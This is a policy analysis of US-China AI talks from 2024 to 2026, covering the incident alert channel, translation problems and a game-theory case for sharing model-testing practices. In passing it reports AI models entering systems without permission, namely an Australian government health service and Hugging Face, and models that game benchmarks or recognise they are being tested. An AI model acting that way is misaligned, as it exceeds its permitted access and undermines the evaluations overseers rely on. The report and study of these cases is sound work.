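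The 2026 talks offer rough evidence that instructions from top leaders seem to matter more than which ministry receives them. The Decoder names Liao Min, a Chinese vice finance minister, as Bessent's early counterpart, and neither man leads a technical agency. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the two sides kept chip export controls out of their September talks on AI, even though economic officials might have been expected to spend their time on trade.

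Beijing may now see a need for technical expertise in the talks. In July 2026 Quartz, citing Reuters, reported that China wanted technical rather than political talks and would spend a month deciding which ministries to send. MacCarthy and Schonander are less confident. They mention a rumor that China might send Cai Qi, a member of the Communist Party's top leadership body, and warn that the mismatch could happen again unless both countries send senior officials together with technical experts.

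### Different positions in the race

When the two governments met in Geneva in May 2024, the United States was clearly ahead in AI and was using export controls to stay ahead. It had banned exports of the best Nvidia chips to China in October 2022 and extended the limits on chipmaking equipment in October 2023. From China's point of view, the United States had proposed to discuss the dangers of advanced AI while trying to stop China from building it.

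Sun and Zhang list this first among the obstacles to cooperation. They write that Washington was building "small yards with high fences" to suppress Chinese technology and would not loosen its controls soon. Suspicion of US motives was still common in 2026. Cai Cuihong, a scholar at Fudan University in Shanghai, favors exchanges on evaluation and red-teaming, but aisafetychina quotes her warning that China would not accept frameworks "defined unilaterally by the US". Chen Xia, a Chinese columnist quoted in Asia Times (2026), is harsher, saying that Washington wants global rules that would lock other countries into permanent disadvantage, while China wants access to technology and a fairer voice.

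Whether a limit on AI would contain China depends on how it is designed. If both countries stopped training larger models on the same day, the United States would keep whatever lead it had. If the limit applied only to models above a certain capability level, it would restrict the leading country first and give the other time to catch up. China would also have to trust the Americans to comply and open its own laboratories to some kind of inspection.

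Kimmel thinks China would be wary even of a balanced offer. He compares AI with nuclear weapons, where China appears to be building toward parity instead of negotiating limits while it is behind. He expects Beijing to see ambitious proposals as a possible way to contain China's rise. One such proposal is a plan for the two countries to declare their computing power and pause AI training by 2029.

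Some American proposals give China reason to worry. MacCarthy and Schonander quote Chris McGuire, another former Biden official, who wants safety agreements that "would likely place some constraints on China's development of AI", along with modest constraints on American capabilities. He also wants tighter export controls to keep the American lead as large as possible. He would handle the controls separately from the safety talks, but a Chinese official could easily read the two as parts of one strategy. MacCarthy and Schonander oppose using safety talks to hold back Chinese models, so they also advise against pressing China to give up open-weight models.

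The best explanation of why China raised export controls at a meeting about safety is that Chinese officials thought safety was partly a pretext for keeping China behind. This also fits the American side. Bessent has said there would probably be no talks if China were ahead, and the leading country has more reason than its rival to want to limit the conversation to the dangers of the newest models.

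There are two reasons to doubt that Chinese officials saw the safety agenda as a trick. Nobody is known to have proposed limits on AI in Geneva, where the Americans had promised only an exchange of views. The Chinese protest against export controls doesn't prove suspicion of the safety agenda either, because China objects to those controls in many settings, including meetings that have nothing to do with AI safety. The officials may have just taken the opportunity to complain.

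Being behind in AI does not fully explain Chinese suspicion, which persisted as the gap closed. According to China Daily, Bloomberg Intelligence estimated in October 2026 that the top Chinese models were about 3% behind their American rivals on benchmark scores, down from 15% earlier in the year. Chinese officials have become more willing to talk, but Cai and Chen were voicing their suspicions during those same months. The controls were still in place, and they probably matter more to China than the scores do.

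### One word for safety and security

The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security. English speakers who work on AI usually separate the two. Safety means preventing harm from the AI system itself, for example when a model pursues a goal its developers didn't intend. Security means protecting against hostile people or states, such as hackers who steal a model. Chinese speakers can make the same distinction by adding words to *anquan*.

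The Chinese word *anquan* can mean either "safety" or "security", so translators have to choose. Two documents from China's standards committee use it in their titles. The rules that warned about models that copy themselves are translated as "security requirements", while the later framework is translated as the "AI Safety Governance Framework". The word can cover very different concerns, as the rules deal with both self-copying models and text that threatens "core socialist values".

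Two delegations could therefore agree on a sentence and mean different things by it. Kimmel points out that in July 2026 Xi called for AI that is "secure and controllable". An American might take this to mean that people can stop a model that misbehaves. In Chinese policy it can also mean that China controls its own technology and doesn't depend on foreign suppliers. A ban on chip exports threatens *anquan* in that second sense, so a Chinese official could raise export controls in a conversation about AI *anquan* without feeling he had changed the subject.

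Other terms cause similar trouble. Jack Shanahan, a retired American general who took part in the unofficial dialogue in Thailand, said it "took us a while to understand" that the Chinese defined lethal autonomous weapons differently (Gu, 2024, *U.S. and China should have a open-minded AI discussion*).

Still, a word is unlikely to have caused the mismatch in Geneva. Both governments employ skilled interpreters, and the Americans had anticipated the problem: the official who briefed reporters named the definition of risk and safety as a focus of the talks. Better definitions also would not have removed the disagreement about chips, which both sides already understood. Kimmel's example of a 2015 cyber agreement shows that careful wording can do little by itself. The two countries promised not to support the theft of trade secrets "with the intent of providing competitive advantages" to companies.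 The agreement didn't last, and neither side trusted the other to judge intent.

American usage has also moved closer to Chinese usage since Geneva. The American testing body, called the AI Safety Institute in 2024, has since dropped "safety" from its name and now focuses on national security.

Differences in vocabulary are the easiest of these problems to fix, and experts on both sides want to work on them. Xiao Qian, a colleague of Sun's at Tsinghua, has proposed a dialogue on terminology and risk frameworks, according to aisafetychina. Paul Triolo, an American consultant who follows Chinese technology, told reporters that he expected the two sides to try to agree on basic terms, such as what counts as a frontier model, at their first meeting under Trump. Describing actual tests would also help. If an American official explains that testers gave a model forty practice networks and counted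 how many it broke into, a Chinese official can understand what they measured without deciding whether to call it safety or security.

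## What changed when the talks resumed in 2026?

Diplomats led the Chinese side in Geneva, and no second meeting followed. In 2026 economic officials took over on both sides. Trump and Xi met three times in about six months, and the two governments agreed on a standing dialogue and an incident channel. They have disclosed much less about what the dialogue will cover. The plan to exchange testing practices comes from the American side and does not appear in the Chinese summaries.

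### Why the talks restarted

Sullivan says Trump's incoming team showed little interest in continuing the Geneva talks. By May 2026, Bessent was discussing guardrails with the Chinese. The most likely explanation is that AI models had become much better at hacking.

Anthropic's Claude Mythos models, for example, are very good at finding flaws in software and working out how to exploit them. Defenders can use such a model to fix the flaws, but a criminal who got hold of one could attack a bank in Shanghai as easily as one in Chicago, so both governments have a reason to keep these models away from criminals. Bessent gave this as the reason for the talks in May.

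Hacking is also easier to discuss than the dangers the Americans raised in Geneva, because every government already deals with it. Chinese officials there reportedly dismissed runaway AI as an academic concern.

Several incidents followed in the summer. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models. Hugging Face's chief executive told the UN Security Council that safeguards on closed American models had blocked his team from using them for defense, so the team used an open model from China instead. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that in June an OpenAI model also entered non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service during an internal training and evaluation exercise. OpenAI reported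 no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records.

These incidents came too late to explain the talks in May, but they may well have encouraged the Americans to propose an alert system in September.

It is hard to tell how much Mythos mattered, because the trade truce also made talks easier. By September 2026 the two governments had held eight rounds of economic and trade consultations and could add AI to the agenda. Biden's officials had no such regular meeting, and they needed six months to arrange the Geneva talks.

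China had also become a more serious competitor. Berkowitz reads the September agreement as acknowledging this. An alert system is of little use with a country whose models can't cause serious incidents, so the Americans had more to gain from one in 2026 than in 2024.

### The Beijing summit in May

Trump's trip to Beijing was the first visit to China by an American president since 2017. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the summit reports that he and Xi agreed to build "a constructive relationship of strategic stability on the basis of fairness and reciprocity". Trump also invited Xi to Washington for the fall.

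Older disputes drew attention away from AI. According to the readout from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, mishandling Taiwan could lead to "clashes and even conflicts". Even in technology, much of the attention went to chips. People debated beforehand whether the head of Nvidia would join the American delegation, according to an analysis from Fudan University.

Both governments were already sending different people from those who dealt with AI under Biden. *Building on progress in China–USA talks on AI* (2026), an essay from SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, compares Trump's first two summits with Biden's 2023 and 2024 meetings with Xi. Foreign ministry and State Department officials dominated the Biden meetings, and only a handful of trade officials attended. In Beijing, Bessent and US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer led a delegation that included the chief executives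 of Apple, Meta, Nvidia and other companies. The heads of ByteDance, Lenovo and Xiaomi came to the state banquet, along with Vice Premier He Lifeng.

SIPRI thinks this mix of people allowed the leaders to discuss more concrete arrangements for AI. That is plausible for the trade officials, who later negotiated the incident channel. The executives' attendance at a banquet is weaker evidence, because it doesn't show that anyone asked them about AI safety.

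### The New York talks in September

Bessent and He Lifeng met in New York the weekend before Xi's state visit. Bessent called the meeting "very successful", according to CNA's *US Treasury chief says meeting with China on trade, AI 'very successful'* (2026). Associated Press' *US Proposes AI Incident Alert System in Talks With China, Bessent Says* (2026) reports that Bessent had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security.

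China's Commerce Ministry announced the meeting four days later, calling it the "first dialogue" on AI under the two countries' economic and trade consultations. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026) lists the rest of the agenda: tariff cuts, new councils for trade and investment, and an extension of the trade truce. The ministry included only one sentence on AI and didn't describe what the two sides had discussed.

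Unlike in Geneva, the two sides reportedly kept chips out of the AI talks, even though Roytburg lists looser chip controls among Xi's top requests that week. Holding the AI talks alongside trade talks may have made this easier, because Chinese officials could raise chips in the trade talks instead.

He Lifeng's involvement also raised the level of the talks. As a vice premier, he can speak for several ministries and ranks well above the department head who led the Chinese side in Geneva.

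### Xi's state visit

Xi flew straight to Washington on September 23, although the UN General Assembly was meeting in New York. SIPRI sees this as a strong sign of how much he valued direct talks with Trump, since China usually makes a point of supporting the UN. The trip doesn't mean China had given up on the UN as the main place to govern AI.

Trump publicly rejected new AI rules that week. On September 22 he told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. Two days later, before meeting Xi, he posted that superintelligence would be a big topic but that he wanted to "leave it exactly where it is". He added that China agreed and that "our guardrail is the DOJ" (the Department of Justice). Hours later Xi stood next to him and said the two countries had a responsibility to keep the development of AI "always under human control".

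Trump's description of China's position is hard to reconcile with China's binding rules for AI companies and its support for an international institution. But Xi's phrase was vague enough that he and Trump could appear together without openly disagreeing.

Bessent was proposing a formal channel while Trump was rejecting controls. Roytburg argues from this that the administration's public posture and private diplomacy "don't fully line up", but the two are more consistent than Roytburg suggests. Trump objects to rules that would slow American companies down, and an alert system would not limit what those companies can build.

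Bessent's proposal, which covered only alerts between the United States and China, was also much narrower than what AI executives were asking for. On September 23, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told the UN Security Council that countries should start with small agreements, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. He said they should then develop ways to verify each other's commitments and set up a global alert system.

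### The two September texts

The White House published its *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the state visit late on September 25. China's list appeared the next day, in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). This is how they describe the agreement on AI, with the American wording as Berkowitz reports it:

| Topic | White House | China |
|---|---|---|
| Name | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
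| Subject | "Risks and benefits related to SI" | "Risks and benefits related to AI" |
| Next round | By November | In November 2026 |
| Incidents | A "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | A "bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" |
| Terminology | Both sides agreed to call the technology "super intelligence" | No such agreement |

After Geneva, each government published its own complaint and left out the other's. This time they published nearly the same sentences with one term changed, so negotiators must have settled the wording together. The texts also support China's description of the New York talks as the first dialogue, because both call the November meeting the next one.

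"Risks and benefits" includes some of what each side wanted in Geneva. A dialogue on this subject could cover biological weapons or AI in farming, and the phrase doesn't indicate how the two sides will divide the time.

AI is seventh of eight items on the Chinese list, between cooperation against drug trafficking and the arrival of two giant pandas at Zoo Atlanta. The list separately states that the two militaries want to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. CBS News reported no major breakthroughs from the visit, but analysts it consulted thought the new working groups could help keep disputes from escalating.

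Model testing isn't on the Chinese list or in Berkowitz's account of the American one. The exchange of testing practices became public six weeks later.

### Bessent's speech on testing

On November 10, Bessent described the exchange at a gala dinner for the National Committee on US-China Relations, a nonprofit that promotes contact between the two countries. According to The Straits Times, his prepared text said the two sides "expect to exchange best practices" for testing models and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology".

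Bessent used the word "expect" for the exchange, but used firmer language for the incident channel, which he said the two sides had "agreed" to establish. He also named no date, agency or type of test for the exchange, so he could have meant anything from a slide presentation by each side to a detailed comparison of how testers try to bring out a model's hacking abilities.

The best sign that Bessent meant the remark seriously is that it was in the prepared text of his speech, which the Treasury released, according to Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026). He was also about to travel to Shenzhen, where Chinese officials could have challenged him on a promise they had never heard of.

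China has said less about it. In *U.S. officials, experts urge continued efforts toward steady, constructive relations with China*, Shi and Liu (2026) covered the dinner for Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency. They reported Bessent's remarks about the new AI dialogue and its purpose of guarding against shared risks, but left out testing and the incident channel. The article was short and covered several speakers, and China had already announced the channel, so the omission doesn't show that China objects to either. According to EconoTimes, China's public summary of the dialogue also did not list pre-release testing among its subjects.

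The two governments also describe their overall relationship in slightly different words. In its September list, China calls for a relationship based on "respect, fairness, and reciprocity", while Bessent spoke of "balance and reciprocity". China wants the United States to treat it as an equal. Bessent wants more balanced trade, and in his speech he talked far more about tariffs, soybeans and market access than about AI.

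### Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19 during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit, a few days after Washington tightened its chip restrictions again. Ng says the meeting lasted about an hour. They also had Iran, tariffs, farm exports and Taiwan to discuss, which can't have left much time for the details of AI.

The meeting produced three different accounts of what the leaders agreed on AI. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) gives the vaguest, reporting that they agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety. Trump said they had discussed superintelligence with strong interest, but he did not give definitions. BigGo Finance is a financial news site and not an especially strong source on diplomacy.

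If the report is right, Trump had moved a little since September, when he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is". But "minimum guardrails" is undefined and might mean only the incident channel. Trump repeated his opposition to global rules at the APEC meeting that day, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

The Chinese readout has one sentence on AI, in which Xi says the two countries should "strengthen communication and coordination" to guard against safety risks and keep AI under human control. This is compatible with Trump's position, since coordination between two governments doesn't require a global rule. The readout includes no remarks on AI by Trump.

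The next day, Bessent described a more specific agreement. He told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and he called this very important. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him variously describing the agreement as covering "any military decisions", "major military actions" and, later, the launch of any "major military operation".

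These versions of the agreement would have very different effects. Suppose a general orders an attack with drones that choose their own targets. The drones would satisfy the narrowest version because a human launched the operation, but they would violate the broadest. A ship's defenses that fire automatically at an incoming missile raise the same problem.

Any of the versions would go well beyond the Lima statement of 2024, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. But China's readout, published by Xinhua, doesn't confirm Bessent's account. It doesn't mention military decisions, and it presents human control as something Xi called for, not as something the two leaders agreed on. The same readout does record an agreement on a plan of action for the relationship as a whole, so China was willing to report at least some agreements.

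Both governments published the nuclear commitment after the Lima meeting. Until China also publishes the military agreement, it is best treated as an American account of a conversation. Xi may have said something about human control that Bessent took to include the military, or Xi may have agreed in private to something China didn't want to publish.

### Was there a separate November round?

According to both September texts, another round of the AI dialogue would take place around November. SIPRI expected it to be technical. On November 17 EconoTimes reported that the governments had not announced a date for the round, and neither appears to have since announced that it took place. There is therefore no public record of who attended or whether anyone discussed evaluation.

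The Shenzhen summit may have been a substitute. Bessent said beforehand that it would advance the dialogue. But an hour-long meeting between two presidents is a poor setting for comparing tests, and the Chinese readout doesn't describe the meeting as a round of the dialogue.

Officials could also have met quietly, but China's Commerce Ministry would probably have mentioned a formal round on AI if one had taken place by November 19. The ministry had announced the September AI talks. Ng reports that the Board of Trade, which the two governments set up this year to negotiate tariff cuts, first met by video on November 13, and that the ministry announced this comparable meeting within a week.

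A delay of a few weeks would not mean much by itself, since the Geneva talks also took longer to arrange than the leaders' announcement implied. But the planned exchange of testing practices in the formal dialogue cannot start until the next round is held.

Trump and Xi have another chance to advance the AI talks at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. AI may not get much attention there because they still have to finish the tariff cuts and decide what happens to the trade truce, which expires on January 10, 2027. Analysts in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) also see the new American chip restrictions and political changes in Washington as tests of the improved relationship.

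### What the incident channel still lacks

The incident channel is the most concrete result of the 2026 talks, but EconoTimes found no public information about who will staff it, which incidents qualify, or what either side must do after an alert.

Suppose a model that an American company is training breaks into a Chinese port's computers. Chinese security staff see an intrusion from American servers and suspect the US government. An early alert could keep the incident from becoming a crisis, but only if several things go right.

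First, the US government has to know what happened. The company may need days to find out, and it may prefer not to tell anyone. The government is still working out how to handle AI incidents at home. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), which describes a report on a workshop with more than 400 participants, lists the sharing of incident information and the division of responsibilities among developers and users as areas for future work.

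Someone then has to decide whether the incident is serious enough to report. NIST's report covers cyberattacks on AI systems as well as harm from misuse, malfunction or unintended actions. If the channel covered all of that, officials would have to report many minor events and the other side might stop paying attention, but if it covered only disasters, the alert about the port might never be sent. The break-in at the Australian statistics service is hard to judge because a model entered a foreign government's system without permission but apparently did not reach any personal records.

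The American official also needs someone to call. A technical agency would understand the incident better, but a military or foreign ministry duty officer could reach the leadership faster. The two militaries are working on their own crisis communications, and the governments haven't explained which line to use when a cyberattack might be an accident or an act of war.

Finally, the Chinese have to believe the alert. A government that had ordered the attack could also blame a malfunctioning model. To convince them, the Americans might have to share records of what the model did, which could reveal how capable it is. In a Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article summarized by EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche argues that one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack because the two countries lack shared criteria for when to give notice and a common understanding of how to respond.

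Bessent's wording also leaves it unclear how alerts would work for open-weight models. He described alerts about serious incidents involving a nation's own models. That covers the port case, because the model was American and the company still controlled it. If criminals in a third country download a Chinese open-weight model and use it to attack an American hospital, the model is Chinese, but the Chinese government may not know about the attack until the US government reports it.

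The channel could still be useful. Even a phone number and two officials who answer it would be better than what existed in 2024, and the governments can settle thresholds later. But they need at least a rough shared idea of which incidents are dangerous, and comparing how they test models would be one way to develop it.

### Have expectations converged?

The two governments now agree on the form of the talks much more than they did in Geneva. They describe the dialogue in nearly the same words, they have put officials of similar rank in charge, and they reportedly kept chips out of the first round. China was also willing to hold bilateral talks without first settling the UN's role.

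There is less evidence that the two governments expect the same conversation. Bessent has spoken about testing before release, alerts and human involvement in military decisions. China has publicly confirmed the alerts, a general exchange about risks and benefits, and a general wish for coordination and human control. At the next round, the Chinese delegation could come ready to discuss AI and economic development and the American delegation could come ready to discuss red-teaming, and both would be consistent with what the governments agreed in September.

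Putting Treasury and trade officials in charge helps because Bessent and He Lifeng have direct access to their presidents, meet regularly, and have other business that gives them a reason to keep meeting when the AI talks go badly. The participants in Geneva had few of these advantages. The drawback is that the AI dialogue could end if the trade truce collapses, because China's Commerce Ministry treats the dialogue as part of the trade consultations.

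Competition hasn't eased either. In the interview where he praised the military agreement, Bessent said American companies must keep their lead because it was the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models, which he said were being used in cyberattacks. Chinese officials who heard that would have reason to wonder whether the Americans wanted to compare safety tests or collect evidence against Chinese companies.

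Neither Bessent nor He Lifeng runs CAISI or CnAISDA, the bodies that would probably have to compare evaluation practices. The delegate lists for the next round will therefore be a better guide to what each side expects than another statement about human control. If both lists include people who test models, the two sides probably mean to discuss testing.

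## Why might both countries gain from sharing evaluation practice?

The argument that both countries would gain has three premises. A dangerous model made in one country can harm people in the other. Tests for danger are immature, and nobody has standardized them. American and Chinese evaluators test models differently, so each may find failures the other misses. If all three are true, each country can protect its own people by helping the other test better.

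Singer made this case most directly in May 2026, when he urged the two governments to begin with how to test models for extreme risks. Much of the supporting research comes from Bucknall and colleagues and from *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025). These sources are not fully independent, because Siddiqui was a lead author of both papers and Singer was one of Bucknall's co-authors.

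### Harm that crosses borders

Singer writes that a model built in San Francisco or Shenzhen can cause catastrophic harm anywhere. Hacking is a clear example, because both countries use much of the same software. Singer notes that the newest models have already found flaws that experts had missed for decades.

Open-weight models make sharing evaluation practice more urgent because they spread easily across borders. Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, estimate that these models are 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones, depending on the ability. An ability that an American company keeps behind safeguards today could appear in a freely downloadable model within about a year. More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed to the report, including staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Alibaba and Huawei.

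China has its own reasons to worry about American models. In DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society writes that Beijing at first treated Anthropic's Mythos as hype or a pretext for restricting Chinese access, but later began to fear that American companies would build powerful hacking models and keep Chinese users out while China's telecom networks and logistics systems remained exposed. Lee thinks this gives China a real incentive to support a protocol on best practices.

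Some of the harm would be indirect. Casper and colleagues argue that a few well-known accidents anywhere can create enough unease to keep everyone from enjoying a technology's benefits. American companies could then lose customers because of an accident at a Chinese company. This is plausible, but it is a weaker reason to cooperate than the risk of a pandemic or an attack on a bank.

The argument from shared danger works best for extreme risks, because other harms mostly stay in one country. A chatbot that encourages a vulnerable user's delusions hurts that user and the people nearby, and better testing of Chinese chatbots would do little for Americans who never use them.

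### Immature tests and different blind spots

Testing a model is harder than testing a car, partly because, as Singer points out, developers update models after release and users discover new abilities in them. Casper and colleagues call AI evaluation an immature field, in which developers quickly learn to game new benchmarks or reach the top scores on them.

Some models also recognize when they are being tested. Casper and colleagues report that Apollo Research, a testing organization, examined Claude 4.6, an earlier Anthropic model, and found that it often remarked that it was being tested. Apollo concluded that its tests couldn't provide reliable evidence of how the model would behave in real use. Both countries will probably face this problem, and neither has solved it.

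The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) reaches similar conclusions from the Chinese side. Its writing group came from Chinese institutions, though a Cambridge researcher helped lead the program behind it. It warns that different benchmarks and red-teaming tasks may produce different verdicts on the same model, and it recommends starting with exchanges of methods and joint evaluations. It assessed 24 countries and found that fewer than 40% had relatively stable arrangements for red-teaming and similar tests. The report doesn't represent any government's position, but it appeared in the same month as Bessent's speech and makes much the same recommendations.

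The two countries would have little to teach each other if their immature tests had the same weaknesses. The best evidence that their weaknesses differ comes from Siddiqui and colleagues, who compared 30 Chinese and 14 American documents on AI, including government policies and company papers. They read the documents in the original languages, sorted 430 quotations by type of risk and type of governance, and judged how closely the two countries agreed on each.

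The American and Chinese documents overlapped moderately on evaluations. Both countries wanted standardized tests before and after release, but they tested for different things. The American documents focused on whether a model would help someone build weapons or carry out cyberattacks. The Chinese documents focused more on what a model says, including politically sensitive content. One Chinese benchmark put hazardous chemicals in the same broad category as gambling and pornography. A model could pass such a test by refusing to name a banned chemical and still be good at helping a chemist solve practical problems.

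The Chinese documents were more demanding in other ways. American policy aimed red-teaming mainly at the most powerful general models, while a Chinese standard required adversarial tests of all kinds of AI systems. Those tests ranged from attackers who see only a model's answers to attackers who control its internal workings, much as anyone can with an open-weight model.

Siddiqui and colleagues collected these documents in April 2024, and many of the American quotations come from a Biden order that Trump has since rescinded. Their comparison is therefore better evidence of the two countries' different habits at the time than of what either tests for now.

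Language is a more likely source of lasting differences. Bucknall and colleagues think international cooperation could be especially useful for testing models in many languages, because doing this well takes varied linguistic and cultural expertise. A safeguard that blocks a dangerous request in English may miss the same request in Chinese slang. American testers could hire Chinese speakers, but Chinese testers probably know more of the tricks Chinese users try.

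Testing a model in both countries helps more when the two groups of testers have different blind spots. Suppose American and Chinese testers each miss 10% of dangerous models. If their mistakes are unrelated, only 1% of dangerous models will get past both. If they always miss the same models, the second set of tests adds nothing and the rate stays at 10%. The real figure is probably somewhere in between, but comparing documents can't show where.

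Competing AI companies have already cooperated on testing. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) describes an exercise in which OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its internal evaluations on the other's public models. This went further than the exchange Bessent described, which involved only sharing information. However, two American companies under the same laws have much less to fear from each other than two governments do.

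### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose each country is about to release a dangerous model. If its testers miss the danger, the release does 100 units of harm to that country and a fraction s of that amount to the other. The harm hits both countries equally if s is 1, as a pandemic might, and only the country that made the model if s is 0.

Testers in each country miss the danger 10% of the time, or 6% if the other country shares its methods. Sharing therefore reduces expected harm by 4 (4% of 100) in the country that receives the methods and by 4s in the country that shares them.

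Sharing also costs the sharer an amount c in lost advantage, for example because the rival learns how to improve its own models. A country's net gain from its own sharing is therefore 4s − c. This is what one country gains in each situation when c is 2:

| What happens | Gain if s = 1 | Gain if s = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither country shares | 0 | 0 |
| It shares, but the other doesn't | +2 | −1 |
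| The other shares, but it doesn't | +4 | +4 |
| Both share | +6 | +3 |

If all the harm crosses the border, a country should share its evaluation practice even if the other country doesn't. It gains 2 by sharing alone. If both countries share, it gains 6, compared with 4 if it holds back while the other shares.

If a quarter of the harm crosses the border, however, each country does better by holding back, whatever the other does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if the other shares, and 0 instead of −1 if the other doesn't. In this prisoner's dilemma, both hold back and get nothing, though each would have gained 3 if both had shared.

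Repeated exchanges can solve the problem. Suppose the two countries share a little in each round, and each stops for good if the other holds back. A country that holds back gains 1 extra in that round but loses 3 in every later one. It gains nothing overall if it values each round at least a quarter as much as the one before. That condition is easy to meet, which is a reason to prefer a standing dialogue to a single meeting. But each side also has to notice when the other is holding back, which is hard when outsiders don't know what methods a country has.

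More generally, a country in this example should share even if it gets nothing back when c is less than 4s. If c is between 4s and 4 + 4s, it should share only as part of an exchange. If c is greater than 4 + 4s, it should not share even in an exchange. When s is 0.25, the two boundaries are 1 and 5.

Much of the disagreement about sharing tests with China is about s and c. Someone who imagines officials comparing how they write up tests for pandemic risks will think s is close to 1 and c is close to 0. Someone who imagines Americans explaining how to bring out a model's full hacking ability will think c is very large. Both could be right, because they have different exchanges in mind. Singer tries to keep s high and c low by limiting the talks to extreme risks and leaving out details that would help the other side build more dangerous models.

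Bucknall and colleagues give a Cold War example with a high s and a low c. In the early 1960s the United States shared basic designs for permissive action links, devices that prevent unauthorized nuclear detonations, with the Soviet Union. An accidental detonation could have started a war that destroyed both countries, so the Americans gained from safer Soviet weapons. The early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing sensitive weapons information.

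Casper and colleagues compare AI developers with Boeing and Airbus, which compete for customers but work together on aviation safety. The comparison probably makes sharing look too easy, because neither planemaker worries that the other will use its safety research to build a weapon. Sharing is therefore less risky for them than for the United States and China.

### What Washington could learn about Chinese AI

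*Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that some former senior American officials responsible for China think dialogue would help American national security even if it produced nothing else. Jeannette Chu, the senior export control attaché at the US embassy in Beijing from 2005 to 2010, said talking is how Americans "get visibility into where China is going" with AI. She wanted to know how China was developing AI, and what was succeeding and failing.

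If American and Chinese testers discussed their work, the Americans could infer which dangers worry the Chinese testers from the questions they ask, and how much testing they have done from how well they answer. American testers can already download and study Chinese open-weight models, as CAISI has done, so they would learn more from talks about unreleased Chinese models and about how Chinese officials decide what is safe.

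In the worked example, learning about Chinese AI is an extra benefit to the United States as the sharer, and it could make an exchange worthwhile even when little harm crosses the border. But China would learn about American AI too. If both sides gain an equal advantage over each other, the gains cancel out, and the intelligence benefit gives the two countries no joint reason to talk.

Some kinds of knowledge would help both countries. According to Sedensky, Bessent has said he wants more transparency between the two leading AI powers. The Straits Times reports him saying that the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". Bucknall and colleagues cite the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries allowed unarmed surveillance flights over their territory, as an example of rivals reducing uncertainty. A government that overestimates its rival may take risks to close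 a gap that doesn't exist. But if two governments discover they are nearly level, both might hurry.

The intelligence argument could also make the exchange less useful. Chu said that without contact Americans would lose the ability to understand China's vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit" them. A Chinese official who read that would have good reason to stick to a prepared statement. If American officials present the talks at home as a way to collect intelligence, they can't easily expect frank answers from China about failed tests. The better case for the talks is that they would make both countries safer, with any insight into Chinese AI as a bonus.

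### Would the leader learn enough?

One objection is that the United States would be teaching China rather than learning from it. Bessent has sometimes described the plan this way. In May 2026, according to The Daily Signal, he said "we're going to put in U.S. best practices, U.S. values" and then spread them to the world.

In the worked example, when s is 1 and c is 2, the United States gains by sharing even if it learns nothing, because fewer dangerous Chinese models get past Chinese testers. Similarly, the American officials who shared nuclear safety devices with Moscow didn't need Soviet designs in return. A country can also be ahead in building models without being ahead in every kind of test. For example, Chinese testers may well know more about Chinese-language attacks.

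Economic theory offers some support for one-sided sharing. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models two countries competing over a technology that brings private benefits and widely shared risks. In the model, the leader can sometimes reduce the risks by sharing other discoveries with the laggard, which in return gives up one dangerous line of work. The deal needs no outside enforcer because both countries are better off keeping it. When the benefit of being ahead is large, however, the deal prevents a race only if the gap between the countries is neither too small nor too large. The model is also an imperfect match for sharing evaluation practice, because its laggard gives up something valuable and nobody has asked China to give up a technology in exchange for testing advice.

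A stronger version of the objection is that China already knows most of what the United States would tell it. Siddiqui and colleagues found that a white paper by Tencent, a Chinese technology company, discussed American model evaluations in 2023. If Chinese testers have read the published methods, an official exchange might cut their miss rate from 10% to 9% rather than to 6%. The sharer's gain would then be s − c, which is negative whenever c is more than 1.

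Published methods leave a lot out. Casper and colleagues recommend that testers document the system's version and environment, how they brought out its abilities, what counted as success, and why the result bears on real danger. In conversation, testers could explain which of these details changed their results and which tests failed. Such explanations are probably the most useful thing the Americans could add to what they have published, though they would help most if the participants had run tests themselves.

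### Safety knowledge that raises capability

Some safety research also makes models more powerful. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a model on people's judgments of its answers. The training makes the model better behaved and more useful.

Tests can have similar effects. Telling a model to "think step by step" began as a way to get better answers, and some developers have since built the instruction into their products. A precise test of a dangerous ability can also help someone trying to build that ability into a model, because it measures their progress. An American official might reasonably fear that a test for hacking would help a Chinese laboratory train a model to hack better.

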